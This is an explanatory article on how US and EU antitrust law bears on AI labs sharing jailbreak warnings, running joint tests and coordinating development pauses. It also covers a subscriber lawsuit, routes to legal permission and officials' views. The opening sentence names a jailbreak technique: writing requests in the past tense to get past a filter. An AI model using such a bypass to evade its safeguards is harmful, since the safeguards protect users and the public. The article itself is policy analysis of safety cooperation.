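A lab reveals nothing about its prices or plans when it warns a rival that requests written in the past tense get past a filter. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyberattack or ways to stop one. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some research that labs might share. The act is about threats to computer systems, so the exemption probably fits a jailbreak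 that turns a model into a hacking tool better than one that gets it to explain how to grow a pathogen. Congress wrote the act to expire in September 2025, so its protection has depended on extensions since then.

The risk rises when a warning describes an unreleased model, as some warnings between members of the Frontier Model Forum might.

OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests to models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that regulators would object to anything deeper. A tester with ordinary API access learns little that a customer couldn't. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would also reduce the legal risk. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing, and companies that notify the government of their project can limit any damages to actual losses. The binding contract that OpenAI and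 Anthropic discussed in early 2026 might have qualified. Musk's proposal for reviews before launch would be riskier, since each reviewer would learn about a rival's next product and might be able to delay it.

Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually judge those standards under the rule of reason. One danger is that a standard shuts out a rival, as in the boiler case. Another is that competitors agree not to do better than the standard. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an arrangement they had presented to the public as cooperation against smog. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Labs would run much less risk if they agreed on a minimum set of tests and left each other free to do more.

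The research act also protects qualifying standards bodies, but generally not the competitors that take part in them. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might therefore have better protection than Google or OpenAI. If the large cloud companies promised each other not to host models without the authority's certificate, that promise would be legally riskier than the standard, because courts treat some joint boycotts as automatically illegal.

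### Could developers agree to pause?

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a joint pause may be the most valuable form of safety cooperation and is also the most likely to break antitrust law. His analysis uses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Testers check models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead's 2025 paper assesses four versions:

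- *Voluntary pauses*: each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. The legal risk is low because there is no agreement.
- *A contract*: the labs promise one another to stop when a model fails. A court could treat this as a restriction on output and condemn it per se.
- *A common auditor*: each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to stop if any model fails. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failure still halts its rivals' work.
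- *A legal requirement*: a law or regulator orders the pause. Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Separate contracts with an auditor may offer less protection than they seem to, because courts can find a single agreement behind them if each company signed on the understanding that its rivals would too.

The features that make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement. In the earlier example of a six-month pause, developers A and B had good reason to keep their word only if each could detect cheating. Detecting it would require precise terms, notices and inspections, all of which a plaintiff could use as evidence in court.

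In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it, which raises a similar question. OpenAI can decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. Felstead thinks the resulting deal might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the courts would not hear an argument that it was bad for one industry.

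AI developers could reply that their case is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, and Felstead thinks this might make a court more sympathetic. They could also cite a 1984 case about college football, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on rules. The Court still ruled against the league. The comparison is also weak, because labs can sell models without agreeing to pause.

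AI developers could better defend an agreement to pause if it were part of a joint project. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover the same flaw in a training method they all use, and they pool researchers to fix it. A promise not to use the method until it is fixed would support that work. Justice Department and FTC guidelines issued in 2000 called for the rule of reason when a restriction was reasonably necessary to a beneficial joint project. This argument might justify pausing one method for a few weeks, but not a general slowdown.

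Opponents of special permission for pauses have two good arguments. The first is that labs could use safety as an excuse to limit competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who points out that industries have often done this through safety standards. Labs that agreed on a slower pace could save money on research and protect their lead, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much of the delay was for safety. The second argument is that labs don't need an agreement. Each can pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and Congress can require every American developer to pause, including any that would refuse to join an agreement.

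This reply is strongest for long pauses, which would need public authority anyway to stop outsiders from taking advantage. It is weaker in an emergency, because Congress is slow and a lab that pauses alone for several months may lose its customers to a less careful rival.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, lists trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders as legal obstacles in addition to antitrust.

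### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs say that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the plan to the employees' July letter. They argue that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but say the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

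Proving an agreement from public statements will be difficult. Altman endorsed pacing in general and made a specific promise only about evaluators, while Musk's statement was only three words long. The July letter asked the government for help, and the Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition.

A 1939 case helps the plaintiffs more. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors letters that each named all eight and demanded limits on cheap showings. The distributors went along with its main demands, and the Supreme Court held that they could form a conspiracy by knowingly joining a plan without discussing it. On this view, Amodei's essay was an invitation and the later training pauses were the acceptance. But OpenAI and Anthropic can point to security failures and safety concerns that would explain those pauses without an agreement.

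The subscribers must also show that they lost something. This is harder because the companies launched a series of models in November, although the subscribers could argue that even better models would otherwise have come out.

The case is still at an early stage, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the companies broke the law. xAI asked the court to separate its part of the case and has tried to invoke arbitration, a private process that could keep its customers' claims out of court. The subscribers opposed the separation in October, as Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused the separation, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November.

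Non-profits sued the same four companies and Meta on 12 November for not slowing down enough. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that the non-profits want a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI. The companies could obey a court-ordered freeze without making an agreement with one another.

### Ways to get permission

Developers could reduce their legal risk in several ways, but few would protect a joint pause from private lawsuits.

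| Route | Who provides it | What it offers | Would it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-review letter | Justice Department | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue | It could, but others could still sue |
| Guidelines or a policy statement | Justice Department and FTC | An explanation of how they will judge a type of cooperation | It could, but others could still sue |
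| Filing under the research act | The companies notify both agencies | The rule of reason, and no triple damages | Probably not, because the act excludes restrictions on output |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | The President, with other officials' approval | A defence in antitrust cases | Possibly, if it serves national defence |
| New exemption | Congress | Whatever protection Congress writes into it | Yes, if the text includes pauses |

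Companies request a *business-review letter* by describing a plan to the department in detail before they carry it out. The department can reply that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided asking partly because a refusal to say would leave them with more uncertainty and a regulator who knows their plans. Even a favourable answer isn't permanent. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that in July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the department's Antitrust Division, so one official might write the letter and another decide whether to stand by it.

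In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC addressed a similar problem in a policy statement, which explained that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to violate antitrust law. The statement covered information such as malware signatures, not prices, customers or business plans. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes it as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but unlikely to settle anything about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

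The agencies' broader guidelines of 2000 included "safety zones" for cooperation that they would normally not challenge. One covered companies that together held no more than 20% of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that these safety zones would help frontier labs. But OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified for a joint research project, since Google, Meta and xAI would have been three independent rivals. If all five had worked together, none of them would have counted as an independent rival.

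The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them. By June 2026, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into cooperation between competitors.

Congress could go further by copying the 2015 cybersecurity exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. The two agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The bill would clearly protect warnings and joint tests, but its wording covers a promise to stop training less clearly. To allow pauses, Felstead suggests amending the research act to permit restrictions on output that respond to a specific danger, are temporary and are open to review.

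Without a new law, the President could use the Defense Production Act to let AI developers coordinate a slowdown. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that follow them a defence in antitrust cases. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used it to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to slow AI development would require an administration that wanted a slowdown, and Trump has rejected one.

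### Who wants an exemption

Amodei wrote in his September essay that it would help if the US government mediated talks between labs, or at least enabled them. He thought the government would not have to take part but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or new laws, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

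Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about starting work that would give the public confidence in OpenAI's safety, and a lab can invite evaluators in without an agreement with its rivals. Amodei also wanted labs to coordinate limits on their rate of progress, and the law is a serious obstacle to that. Subscribers could sue even if the agencies granted a "waiver", because it would bind only the agencies, which can't create a new exemption by themselves.

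Some requests have gone beyond a narrow waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse, but accepts that safety talks could go ahead if they were properly structured.

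Antitrust officials from both parties have been sceptical, according to statements that Mondaq collects:

- Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law had enough room for safety work. He said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting."
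- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor under President Biden, wrote that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption" from them.
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. He added that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

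Kanter is probably right about sharing vulnerabilities and testing released models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller likewise thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a nervous lawyer can still advise against cooperation despite such assurances. Doubts about the law have reportedly already limited what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tell one another about distillation.

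Written guidance would reduce that uncertainty and carries less risk than an exemption. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance. One noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, but neither it nor the FTC appears to have issued any by early December.

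### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to American labs if their agreement affects competition in Europe. It covers informal coordination ("concerted practices") as well as agreements, and a single meeting at which one company reveals its plans to competitors can be enough to violate it. European customers can't collect triple damages, but the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

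A 2021 case shows how the European Commission treats cooperation on safeguards. It fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid, and had assured one another that they wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their work, such as a standard nozzle for filling the tanks. By the same logic, AI labs could probably agree on how to test a filter, but not to limit how well their filters work.

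EU law also exempts some joint research automatically. For competitors, the exemption generally applies only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%, so the leading labs might not qualify.

A joint pause might receive fuller consideration in Europe than under the American per se rule. Article 101(3) can in principle excuse any agreement that meets four conditions: it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Labs could argue that their customers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. But the labs would have to prove that they met all four conditions, including that pausing separately would not have been enough.
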